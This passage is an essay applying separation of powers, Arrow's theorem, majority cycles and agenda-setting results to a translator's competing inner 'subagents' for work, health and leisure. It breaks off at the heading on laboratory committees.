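Deadlock is sometimes useful. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in his lecture notes that dividing power makes legislation harder to pass, which is an advantage if the main problem is that officials pass too much of it. But a veto also protects changes that nobody voted for. In his example, both houses and the president enact a law that bans any consideration of race, and a court then reads it as permitting some. That reading survives as long as either house or the president prefers it, because any of them can block a correction. The translator's work subagent could similarly read "stop at six" as "stop at the end of the page", and that reading would survive if her fear of the deadline could veto any clearer wording.

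Adding a veto doesn't always make policy change less likely, because the veto can partly replace another restraint. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) compares presidents who can act alone with presidents who need the consent of Congress. In its model, voters offset the risk of a biased president by how they reward and punish him at elections, and they rely less on this blunt method when Congress can check him.

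When deadlock does occur, people may give up the checks. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, the legislature always blocks reform, and voters decide in a referendum whether to give the executive special powers. Voters lose 1 if the policy turns out wrong for the circumstances. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the country needs reform, they expect to lose 0.8 if they keep the checks, and 0.2 plus whatever the executive takes if they grant special powers. They will therefore grant the powers if they expect to lose no more than 0.6 to the executive. Real voters have made similar choices. In 1999 Hugo Chávez won 72 per cent support in a Venezuelan plebiscite that moved legislative powers to the executive, and voters in Ecuador and Bolivia approved similar changes by 64 and 61 per cent about ten years later.

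Such voters may be right. *Energy Versus Safety* (Noble, 2021) shows that letting an executive act alone can improve both accountability and voters' welfare, even in some cases where the legislator is more likely to share the voters' preferences. But when Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2022) tested this choice in a laboratory, subjects weakened the controls on harmful reforms as well as beneficial ones and lost money as a result. Frustration with a blocked system seems to make people careless about which reforms they allow.

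### One party in several offices

Madison expected people to defend the office they held. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that American government no longer works this way. In a lecture on the same theme, summarised in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes held that the central dynamic of government is competition between parties, not between branches. A senator who blocks a president of her own party defends the Senate's powers but may damage the party she depends on for re-election, so she has much less motive to resist him, even though she still has the means. If the other party wins the presidency, her motive returns, although the constitution has not changed.

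The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that separation of powers breaks down when members of Congress object to presidential power only under presidents they oppose. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* claims that several notable clashes between branches would not have happened if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House. It argues that even when courts checked some of the first Trump administration's plans, the challenge came mainly from liberal justices. A list of famous clashes is weak evidence because it omits objections that party colleagues settle in private, but the pattern is what Levinson and Pildes would predict.

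Madison had seen parties ruin Pennsylvania's Council of Censors. His answer in *Federalist* 51 was a large republic, with so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom combine except for just purposes. But national parties unite many of those interests into majorities. Separation of powers may still be worth having when parties are strong. In *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, Forteza and Pereyra find that it clearly benefits voters in highly polarised systems with uncompetitive elections. Voters there have less hope of restraining officials by voting.

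### Proposing, approving and acting

Suppose the translator divides control of her evenings, so that leisure proposes a timetable, health approves it and work carries it out. Madison's demand for motives is easier to meet here than in a government, because a health subagent is by definition the part of her that pushes against late nights, while an official may not care about the powers of his office. But she has no electorate that can dismiss an office-holder. The closest she has is interests without an office, such as her friendships, and they have little to threaten work with. The calculation that held one official to 30 therefore applies only if a subagent can lose its office.

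The order of decisions carries over better. Health could set her bedtime, and work and leisure could then divide the evening. Health gets none of the extra hours if she stays up, so it has no reason to keep her up until midnight, but it might send her to bed at eight. Acemoglu's legislators face a similar choice when they vote on taxes, and a default rate applies if they reject the proposal. A default bedtime of eleven would protect work and leisure in the same way if they rejected health's proposal.

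Dividing the offices doesn't by itself stop one subagent from capturing all of them. Work might start by writing the proposals. At ten at night it could offer health a choice between one more hour now and three late nights next week, leaving out the option of asking the publisher for more time. Health would still have its veto but would use it to pick the lesser evil. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* reaches a related result for societies with little cohesion, where individual vetoes can prevent violent contests over the government's power to persecute. Those vetoes survive an autocratic shock only if the chief executive doesn't control the legislative agenda. By the same reasoning, the part of the translator that acts shouldn't also decide which options the approving part considers.

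If leisure held the veto, work could offer it a free Friday in exchange for its approval, just as it could bargain with leisure to stop resisting. It is safer to give the veto to the subagent that loses most from the decision, which for late nights is health. Madison's rule about appointments also suggests that work shouldn't choose which subagent reviews its conduct. If she holds the review on a Sunday she has spent at her desk, work may be choosing the reviewer, because the book is all she can think about. She could hold the review after a walk with a friend instead.

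The translator may also have an aim that works across her offices like a political party. Suppose she badly wants people to admire her. She then works on the book partly for good reviews, runs partly for her looks, and socializes partly with people who might praise her. A famous author asks her to take on a second translation with an impossible deadline. Leisure proposes accepting because the launch parties will be splendid, Health approves with the photographs in mind, and Work starts that night. All three offices have done their jobs and none has objected, so she may not notice the problem until a month later, when she is too tired to read the page.

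## Majority cycles among the parts of an agent

The translator could let all three subagents vote on everything instead of giving each office to one of them. Majority rule needs no ruling goal or permanent judge. It also needs no common scale for work, health and leisure, since each subagent only has to prefer one option to another. But the majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each subagent's preferences are consistent.

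Suppose she has three plans for Saturday. Under plan A she translates all day and has a late dinner with friends. Under plan B she translates in the morning, runs in the afternoon and goes to bed early. Under plan C she walks in the hills with friends all day. Her subagents rank the plans as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | A | B | C |
| **Health** | B | C | A |
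| **Leisure** | C | A | B |

Work and leisure prefer A to B, work and health prefer B to C, and health and leisure prefer C to A, so each plan loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Cycles are not very common with three voters and three options. If each subagent's ranking were chosen at random from the six possible, the chance of a cycle would be 12 in 216, or one in eighteen. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows.

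An agent that obeys such majorities can lose money. Suppose she has booked plan A and can change the booking for five pounds. Health and leisure vote to pay for a change to C. Work and health then vote to pay for a change to B, and work and leisure vote to pay for a change back to A. She now has her original plan and 15 pounds less, which is worse for all three. The owner of the three computers lost money in the same way because his own preferences were circular, but Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow’s Theorem II* (2010) points out that a group can cycle like this even if no member's preferences are circular. Wentworth's committee, which acts only unanimously, would have refused all three changes.

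### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow's work helps answer whether a better voting method would avoid the problem. He listed conditions a good method should meet and asked which of all possible methods met them. The conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with subagents in place of citizens. A method takes a ranking, which may include ties, from each of a finite number of subagents and produces a preference for the whole agent.

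1. Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings. With three subagents and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every subagent strictly prefers x to y, so does the whole.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no subagent whose strict preferences the whole always shares, whatever the others prefer.
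5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every subagent ranks x against y the same way in two combinations of rankings, the whole also ranks x against y the same way in both.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method of combining the subagents' rankings meets all five of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, its result contains no cycles, it ranks one option above another whenever every subagent does, no single subagent always decides the result, and its ranking of two options depends only on how the subagents rank those two. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. Always following the work subagent fails the fourth because that subagent then decides every result.

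The Borda count, which awards points by rank and is named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, fails the fifth. Suppose there are four plans for Sunday, and each subagent gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, two to its third and one to its last. Work ranks them P, Q, R, S, while health and leisure both rank them Q, P, R, S. Q wins by 11 points to P's 10. If work then moves Q to the bottom of its list, Q falls to 9 and P wins, although no subagent has changed its preference between P and Q. Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was meant for honest people. The translator's work subagent may not be honest, since it can persuade her that an early finish would ruin the book.

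By the theorem, if the translator constructs a ruling goal only from her subagents' rankings, that goal will either reproduce a single subagent's strict preferences or violate one of the other four conditions.

### Which conditions fit one mind

Arrow called his conditions value judgments about citizens, so they need a new defence when the voters are parts of a person. Kenneth May, a mathematician, soon applied Arrow's framework to individuals. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that people who judge options by several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, and that in many economic situations no utility function describes their preferences even approximately. Kavka described a common view that individual choice is much less troublesome than collective choice. If May was right, that view is too optimistic.

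Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause developed the idea in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010) explains that such an agent judges options along several dimensions with no common measure, so by Arrow's theorem it generally has no single ranking of them. Krause calls the agent's method of choosing among its conflicting rankings its "character". Two translators with the same three subagents could therefore behave quite differently if one satisfies whichever interest has gone unmet longest and the other always protects her sleep.

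The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 1985 to using the theorem in this way. A voting method has to handle any ranking because voters can change their minds. But a moral value such as kindness can rank a given set of options in only one way, so there is no point in demanding a method that would also handle other rankings. The translator's subagents seem less fixed than moral values, since her health subagent prefers the sofa to a run when she has a cold. Hurley could reply that running with a cold is a different option from running without one.

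In *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder (2014) treats a person's identities as the voters and keeps the condition of unrestricted domain, partly because a theory of how people form preferences should cover different people, whose identities conflict in different ways. Even if each identity's ranking is fixed, Arrow's impossibility result may still apply. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) agrees that unrestricted domain is inappropriate for some fixed criteria, such as those scientists use to compare theories, but points out that variants of Arrow's theorem need only a domain that is "rich" in a technical sense.

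Other variants need just one combination of rankings, but assume that if the subagents divide over x and y exactly as they divide over z and w, the whole agent must treat the two pairs alike. There is good reason for a constitution not to satisfy this assumption, since it might let the health subagent overrule the others about bedtimes but not about commas, even when the votes are the same.

But dividing decisions by subject can also produce cycles. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving each person the final say over some private matter can conflict with weak Pareto. Suppose the translator is invited to parties on Friday and Saturday, and can go to at most one. Her rules let health decide whether she goes out on Friday, because she runs early on Saturday, and let leisure decide whether she goes out on Saturday. Health would most like her to stay in, and ranks Saturday's party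 last because it will go on until dawn. Leisure prefers Friday's party to Saturday's, and either to staying in. Work also prefers Friday's party to Saturday's, since she plans to translate on Sunday.

Health has the authority to rank staying in above Friday, and Leisure uses its own to rank Saturday above staying in, but all three subagents prefer Friday to Saturday. Separate jurisdictions have therefore produced a cycle without any majority vote, so they don't guarantee that every decision is final. She can end the cycle by overriding one subagent's authority or by accepting Saturday's party, even though every part of her would rather go on Friday.

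The independence condition is easier to give up inside one mind. Arrow defended it partly by arguing that nobody can observe people's preferences among options that aren't available. But the translator can find out how she feels about an imaginary plan by thinking about it. If leisure ranks ten other plans between C and A, that suggests the gap between them matters to it. However, political theorists also value independence because methods that violate it tend to reward voters for misreporting their preferences, and subagents that compete for an evening have the same incentive to misreport.

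### Comparing strengths

Rankings leave out how strongly each subagent prefers one plan to another. Suppose the translator scores the three Saturday plans from 0 to 10 on behalf of each subagent and adds up each plan's scores.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Health** | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| **Leisure** | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 13 | 16 | 18 |

C wins and the cycle is gone. But if work's scores ran from 0 to 30 instead, they would be 30, 18 and 0. The totals would become 33, 28 and 18, and A would win, even though work's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between its options would be the same. Sen proved in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's result unless one can also compare those strengths between people.

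Arrow thought it made no sense to add a magnitude in one person's mind to a magnitude in another's. This objection has less force against adding up the translator's wishes, which are all in the same mind. She often knows that she would much rather see a friend than finish a page. But her strongest feeling at a given moment may be a poor guide to what matters, as it often is for people trying to give up smoking. Somebody also has to decide how many points of health are worth one point of work, and once that rate is fixed, the totals are a ruling goal. Lee and colleagues' logarithmic pooling likewise ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so much depends on who sets the weights.

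Grading requires a little less. Suppose the work subagent grades plan A excellent, B acceptable and C terrible. The health subagent grades A poor, B excellent and C good, and the leisure subagent grades A acceptable, B poor and C excellent. The middle grade is "acceptable" for A and B and "good" for C, so C wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their middle grades meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading. But the subagents must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies.

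### Ties and vetoes

The translator could also ask for less consistency. Faust's two souls can't produce a strict cycle by majority vote, because a majority of two is unanimous. But suppose one soul ranks three options C, A, B from best to worst, and the other ranks them B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C. If a tie meant that two options were equally good, A and C would be equally good too, yet both souls prefer C to A.

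One response is to require transitivity only of the agent's strict preferences, so that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z, but its ties need not be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if all of Arrow's other conditions remain in place, every method left gives two powers to some group of the parts, called an oligarchy. If all its members strictly prefer x to y, so does the whole agent. If any one member strictly prefers x to y, the agent never prefers y to x, so each member has a veto. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

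If the translator's oligarchy consists of work and health, she prefers B to C, because both parts do, and treats A as tied with each. Leisure ranks B last, but this makes no difference because leisure is outside the oligarchy. If leisure joins, all three plans are tied. A larger oligarchy takes account of more of her interests but tends to leave more plans tied.

These ties can still cost her money. Suppose work and health are in the oligarchy and she has booked plan B. She accepts a free change to A because the two are tied, then a free change from A to C because those are tied too. Then she pays five pounds to go from C back to B, which she strictly prefers. She can protect herself by refusing every change that isn't a definite improvement, but then her plans will depend heavily on what she happened to book first.

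Binder obtained similar results for identities that leave some options unranked, as a parent might refuse to rank a child against a sum of money. Under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity dictates the whole person's preferences, even which options are left unranked. If power is spread somewhat more evenly, no method can guarantee even that the person's preferences are free of cycles. Binder avoids these results by requiring some minimal consistency among the identities, which limits the conflicts the method has to handle.

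### From one dimension to two

A shared way of seeing the options can provide this kind of consistency. When the translator was choosing how many evenings to work, her work subagent wanted five, leisure three and health two, and each preferred numbers closer to its own ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Three evenings, the middle ideal, beats every other number by a majority, because work and leisure vote against anything lower, and health and leisure against anything higher. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's ideal at the top.

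Most plans differ in more than one way. Suppose the translator also has to choose how many hours a week she goes out. Her work subagent wants ten hours of evening work and no going out. Her leisure subagent wants the reverse, and her health subagent wants neither, so that she can rest. Each subagent prefers plans closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance. The table below shows these distances for four plans.

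| Hours of work, hours out | Work | Health | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4, 4** | 7.2 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| **4, 0** | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| **9, 5** | 5.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| **7, 7** | 7.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

She starts with four hours of each. The work and health subagents vote to stop going out. Work and leisure then vote for nine hours of work and five of going out, and health and leisure vote to change that to seven of each. Every vote passes by two to one, but the final plan is worse for all three subagents than the one she started with.

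The core is the set of options that no majority would replace. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that when options vary in several dimensions, a core exists only if the voters' preferences meet special conditions. In the standard case, with an odd number of voters, a core option must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must pair off so that the two in each pair want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. For three subagents that each prefer options closer to their own ideal, this means the three ideals must lie on a straight line. If the leisure subagent's ideal shifts slightly off the line, the core disappears.

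Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer options closer to their ideals and there is no core, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. The sequence can end far outside the area between the voters' ideals, for example at a plan under which the translator works and goes out until she collapses. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a much wider class of smooth preferences and gave conditions under which the steps can be tiny. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

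The difficulty remains even if preferences within each dimension are well behaved. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proves that when a group's members rank options separately on each dimension, any method meeting Arrow-type conditions lets one dimension dominate, even if preferences are single-peaked within every dimension. For instance, the translator might have to settle her hours of work first and use her hours out only to break ties.

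McKelvey's theorem proves that a path exists, but not that anyone will follow it. Somebody has to propose the right options in the right order, and real committees limit what members may propose. The voters also have to support each step without considering what comes next. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems*, considers voters who look ahead. Such a voter may prefer b to a but vote against b because, if b won, a majority would replace it with c, which the voter thinks is worse than a.

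Such foresight would have stopped the translator at four hours of each. Health gains from the first vote, but it loses badly if work and leisure then agree on nine hours and five. The same reasoning makes all three of her original Saturday plans stable. If she has booked A, leisure would like to change to C, but a majority would then change C to B, which leisure ranks last. Leisure therefore votes to stay with A. Similarly, work would block a change from B, and health would block a change from C. The cycle then shows up as inertia, and she keeps whichever plan she had. This requires subagents that can predict one another's votes, which a craving for dinner with friends may not be able to do.

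### Cycles in real people

May tested his prediction by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Partner x was the most intelligent, followed by y and then z. The order was y, z, x for looks and z, x, y for wealth. The students compared two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and couldn't declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May explained this as majority rule among criteria, since each chosen partner was better on two of the three.

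Random answers would not explain the result. If the students had tossed coins, about 15 or 16 would have had circular preferences, but roughly half of those cycles would have run in the other direction. Another explanation fits nearly as well as May's. If each student considered only one criterion at each choice, picked at random, instead of counting up criteria, the student would choose x over y two times in three, and likewise y over z and z over x. The chance of all three choices is (2/3)³, or 8/27, so about 18 of 62 students would show May's pattern and about two the reverse.

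Another reason a good fit with a voting model is weak evidence of voting is that an observer free to invent enough subagents can explain any pattern of choices between pairs. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority decisions by voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs. To make a group prefer x to y, one can add two voters who both rank x just above y and disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Repeating this for each pair produces the full pattern.

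Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that psychologists have often mistaken changing preferences for circular ones. In their example, a student offers his adviser two places to meet and records her choices. Two-thirds of the time she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent each day, but the places she chooses most often from each pair over the term form a cycle.

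They propose a test that allows for this. If a person always has some consistent ranking, though not always the same one, her choice frequencies must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes the test. A second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time. If her choices came from a mixture of consistent rankings, both preferences would hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, and she would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often. She does so only 70 per cent of the time, so no such mixture can explain her choices.

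Regenwetter and colleagues used this approach to re-examine data from more than 20 studies that tested for circular preferences. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, four violated the limits significantly, about as many as expected by chance. In the most famous study, published in 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky used eight students selected from 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. In the re-examination, only one of the eight failed the test. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets of five. One student failed significantly, in two of the three sets. The clearest exceptions came from an experiment on birds, in which four of 12 failed.

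In simulations, the test rejected about 77 per cent of randomly chosen alternatives, so it would usually have detected violations. But passing it doesn't prove that people have consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data.

Later experimenters have looked for cycles in choices that seemed more likely to produce them. Three dice can beat one another in a cycle. If the first has faces 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7, with each number appearing twice, then the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox of this type and concluded that people's preferences among them could be predictably circular, even after allowing for random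 variation among consistent rankings. Their conclusion is still disputed. Michael Birnbaum reanalysed their data in 2020 with a model that separates preferences from errors, and Butler published a reply.

Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that such choices can even be justified. The dice make this plausible for a single contest. Someone who will win a prize if her die beats her opponent's should choose whichever die is more likely to beat that one, and her choices will form a cycle. Paying repeatedly to exchange one Saturday plan for another is harder to justify.

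The evidence suggests that people's preferences change over time more often than they form a cycle at any one moment. In a composite agent, this looks more like subagents taking turns in charge, as in Hobbes's account of deliberation, than like a vote. The translator can still lose money this way. Suppose she has booked plan B. On Wednesday she misses her friends and pays five pounds to change to C. On Thursday an email from her editor frightens her into paying another five for A, and on Friday she is so tired that she pays five more to go back to B. She has lost 15 pounds, even though her ranking was consistent on each day.

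## How rules of procedure stop majority cycles

Most legislatures don't constantly reverse themselves, even though majority votes can in theory lead from any plan to any other. In 1996 the economist Thomas Stratmann looked for cycles in federal grants to American congressional districts between 1985 and 1990, and found that the same districts tended to keep winning. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had proposed an explanation for such stability in 1979. McKelvey's theorem assumes that anybody can propose anything at any time, but legislatures have rules about who may propose what. An option can therefore survive even though a majority would like to replace it, because no one is allowed to put the replacement to a vote. Shepsle called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium.

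### One issue at a time

In Shepsle's model, each committee drafts proposals on the issues within its jurisdiction, and an amendment rule limits how the full assembly may change them. Under a strict "germaneness" rule, members may amend a bill only on the issue it already deals with, so they can't add a clause about submarines to a bill about farm subsidies.

In the simplest version, everyone votes on every issue, without committees, but each proposal may change only one issue. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) credits the idea to Shepsle and, independently, to Gerald Kramer in 1972. A combination of positions is an equilibrium if the position on each issue is the one a majority prefers, given the positions on all the others.

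Suppose five people have to agree on a pair of numbers. Each has an ideal pair and prefers pairs closer to it in straight-line distance. The ideals below come from a laboratory experiment described later.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First number** | 51 | 30 | 25 | 48 | 67 |
| **Second number** | 59 | 52 | 72 | 84 | 60 |

The middle ideal is 48 for the first number and 60 for the second. If the committee votes on one number at a time, it settles at (48, 60), because a majority will oppose any change to either number alone. But B, C and D all prefer (47, 61), which would win by three votes to two if members could change both numbers at once. From there A, D and E would vote to move the first number back to 48, and A, B and E would then vote to move the second back to 60, returning the committee to (48, 60). The one-issue rule prevents this cycle by forbidding only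 the first step, which changes both numbers at once.

Such an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. Each issue must have a limited range of positions, and the choice on one issue must not restrict the choices available on another. With the other issues held fixed, each member's preferences must be single-peaked around one favourite position, and they must change smoothly as the other issues change. With two issues and an odd number of voters, each position on one issue then gives a single middle favourite on the other. Replacing each position in a pair with the middle favourite given the other position defines a continuous function from pairs to pairs. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this replacement leaves at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium. Shepsle's proof also covers bodies that decide different issues by different methods, so the translator could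 set her bedtime by health alone and her hours of work by majority vote.

There may be more than one equilibrium if the best choice on one issue depends on the choice made on another. Suppose all three of the translator's subagents think that a midnight bedtime goes best with three hours of evening work, and a ten o'clock bedtime with one hour. If she now works three hours and goes to bed at midnight, a vote to change only her bedtime or only her hours will fail. She can be stuck there even if every subagent would prefer the early night with one hour of work.

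The order of votes can matter too. De Donder and colleagues consider voters who choose both the quantity of a public good and its type, such as the size and location of a library. If they choose the size first, they reach the same result as under separate voting. If they choose the location first, that choice affects who is in the middle in the vote on size, so some voters have reason to vote for a location they like less. When members care only about straight-line distance, as in the committee of five, the order makes no difference.

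Committees create more stable outcomes because they can refuse to act. Suppose only E may open discussion of the first number, which is now 55. E would like 67, but once discussion is open, the others can amend any proposal to 48. E therefore proposes nothing, and the number stays at 55. Shepsle (1985) warns that calling committees "gatekeepers" describes their power without explaining it. E has this power only as long as the other four cannot open the discussion without E.

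### How to divide the issues

The one-issue rule stops cycles by preventing deals, including some worth making. The translator's work subagent wanted ten hours of evening work a week and no going out, leisure wanted the reverse, and health wanted neither. If the subagents vote on each activity separately, health and leisure vote down all evening work, and health and work vote down all going out, so she does neither. Work and leisure would both prefer five hours of each, but the rule blocks that deal because it changes two issues at once.

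She could instead let the subagent that cares most about each activity decide how many hours it gets. The work subagent would then choose ten hours of work, and the leisure subagent would choose ten hours out. This is stable, since neither gains by cutting its own activity, but all three would be better off with five hours of each.

Dividing the issues differently gives a better result. Suppose her subagents vote first on the total number of busy hours, and then on how to split them. Work and leisure both want a total of ten, so ten wins. On the split, work wants every hour for the book and leisure wants every hour for friends, while health's ideal gives the two equal time. The middle position, an even split, wins. The table shows how far each result is from each subagent's ideal.

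| Procedure | Hours of work, hours out | Work | Health | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote on each activity** | 0, 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| **Each activity has its own subagent in charge** | 10, 10 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| **Vote on the total, then the split** | 5, 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The subagents' preferences are the same in every row, so stability alone isn't enough to recommend a procedure. Whoever defines the issues has considerable power over the result, even if they can't vote.

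### Take it or leave it

Another way to stop a cycle is to let one member make a single proposal and have the others choose between it and a fixed fallback. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this arrangement in local referendums on public spending. The proposer, called the agenda setter, might be a school superintendent who wants as large a budget as possible. Voters can reject the proposed budget but can't substitute a smaller one.

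Suppose the voter in the middle wants to spend 100 and dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. If the budget will be 80 when the proposal fails, the setter can ask for 120 and win. With a fallback of 40 the setter can get 160, and with a fallback of zero, 200. In general, for a fallback q below the middle voter's ideal m, the most the setter can get is

2m − q.

A lower fallback leads to higher spending. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because the threat of having no schools then disappears. If the fallback is already at or above the middle voter's ideal, the setter can't raise spending above it.

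A later change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget was often left with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat.

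The translator's health, leisure and work subagents wanted two, three and five evenings of work a week. If work makes the only proposal and she will otherwise work two evenings, leisure will accept four. If she will otherwise work one evening, leisure will accept five, the number work wants. Work might get the same result without changing the fallback, by convincing the translator that she will miss the deadline and lose the contract without its plan. A default of three evenings, written down in advance, would prevent work from threatening leisure with a worse outcome.

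### Several votes and one proposer

A setter who can make several proposals in a row may have much more power. Suppose the translator's wish to be admired has no vote but controls which plans occur to her. Her three plans for Saturday are a day of translating (A), a morning's work and then a run (B), and a walk in the hills with friends (C). This wish adds a day at a book fair full of people who know her work (D). It ranks the plans D, A, B, C, since hardly anybody will see her in the hills. The other subagents rank them as follows.

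| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | A | B | C | D |
| **Health** | B | C | D | A |
| **Leisure** | C | D | A | B |

She has settled on C, and all three voting subagents prefer C to D. If there is time for exactly three votes, she will still end up at the book fair. The pattern of preferences comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which explains the result by working backwards.

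In the last vote, the setter will propose whichever plan it likes best among those that can win. It can replace C only with B, and B only with A, but it can replace A with D. Now consider the vote before that, with B as the current plan and A as the proposal. If the subagents accept A, D will replace it in the last vote. If they reject A, it will replace B in the last vote anyway. They are therefore choosing between D and A, and health and leisure prefer D. They face the same choice in the first vote, when the setter proposes B, because accepting B leads to D and rejecting it leads to A. Health and leisure therefore vote yes three times and give up C, which they both prefer to D, because none of the three votes gives them a way to keep it.

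Subagents that never looked ahead would make the same three changes. Foresight stopped the earlier cycle because the leisure subagent kept a plan for fear of what might replace it. But foresight does not protect the subagents against a single proposer with a deadline.

Ali and colleagues prove that the setter always gets its favourite option, given enough rounds, if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that both the setter and a majority prefer some alternative to every other option. This condition usually fails when options vary on a single issue, because the setter can't improve on anything between its own ideal and the middle voter's. It also fails with two issues if the setter's ideal lies outside the area between the voters' ideals. It almost always holds with three or more issues, if members prefer options closer to their ideals. Voters can then agree closely with one another, start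 from a plan they all like, and still end up at the setter's distant ideal. A setter with only one or two issues can gain by adding another, even one already settled as it wishes.

This result requires the deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which members can reconsider a decision forever and the setter is severely constrained. A clever setter therefore has reason to invent deadlines, so the translator should be wary of any line of thought that starts from the need to decide tonight.

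### Agendas fixed in advance

The setter also loses power if it has to announce all its proposals before the first vote. In the Saturday example, its best list is then A followed by B. If the subagents reject A, B will beat C in the next vote, so the first vote is effectively a choice between A and B. Work and leisure prefer A to B, so A wins the first vote and then beats B in the second. The setter gets its second choice, but no list will get it D.

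The reason is that C "covers" D. Option X covers option Y if a majority prefers X to Y and every option that beats X also beats Y. A majority prefers C to D, and the only plan that beats C is B, which also beats D. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters look ahead, a setter with a fixed list can reach only options that the starting point doesn't cover. In 1981 they had concluded more generally that rules for building agendas constrain majority decisions even when everybody votes strategically.

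The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. In the example it consists of A, B and C. When there is no core, this set offers a kind of stability, since it rules out some options without picking a single winner. In 2006 William Bianco and colleagues re-examined most of the existing laboratory experiments on committees and found that more than 90 per cent of the points the committees chose lay in the uncovered set.

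### Larger majorities

A committee can also make change harder by requiring more than a bare majority. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with d issues and standard assumptions about preferences, at least one option cannot be replaced if a change needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. This fraction is two-thirds for two issues and three-quarters for three, and it approaches unanimity as the number of issues grows.

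The committee of five therefore needs four votes. A's ideal, (51, 59), is stable because A will oppose any change and the other four ideals surround it, so no move can please all four other members. But (48, 60), which was stable under the one-issue rule, no longer is. If members can change both numbers, (48.1, 60.25) beats it by four votes to one, with only B against. Different outcomes are stable under the two rules, so a committee that switched from one to the other might start changing its decision again.

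With three subagents and two issues, a supermajority rule requiring more than two-thirds needs all three votes, so every subagent has a veto. This rule would have kept the translator in the hills, because each of the other plans is worse than C for at least one subagent. Requiring a larger majority without giving any subagent a veto does little to restrain a setter who can trade favours. Ali and colleagues show that if proposals can include payments between members, the setter can get all or nearly all of what it wants under any voting rule that gives no member a veto.

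### Committees in the laboratory

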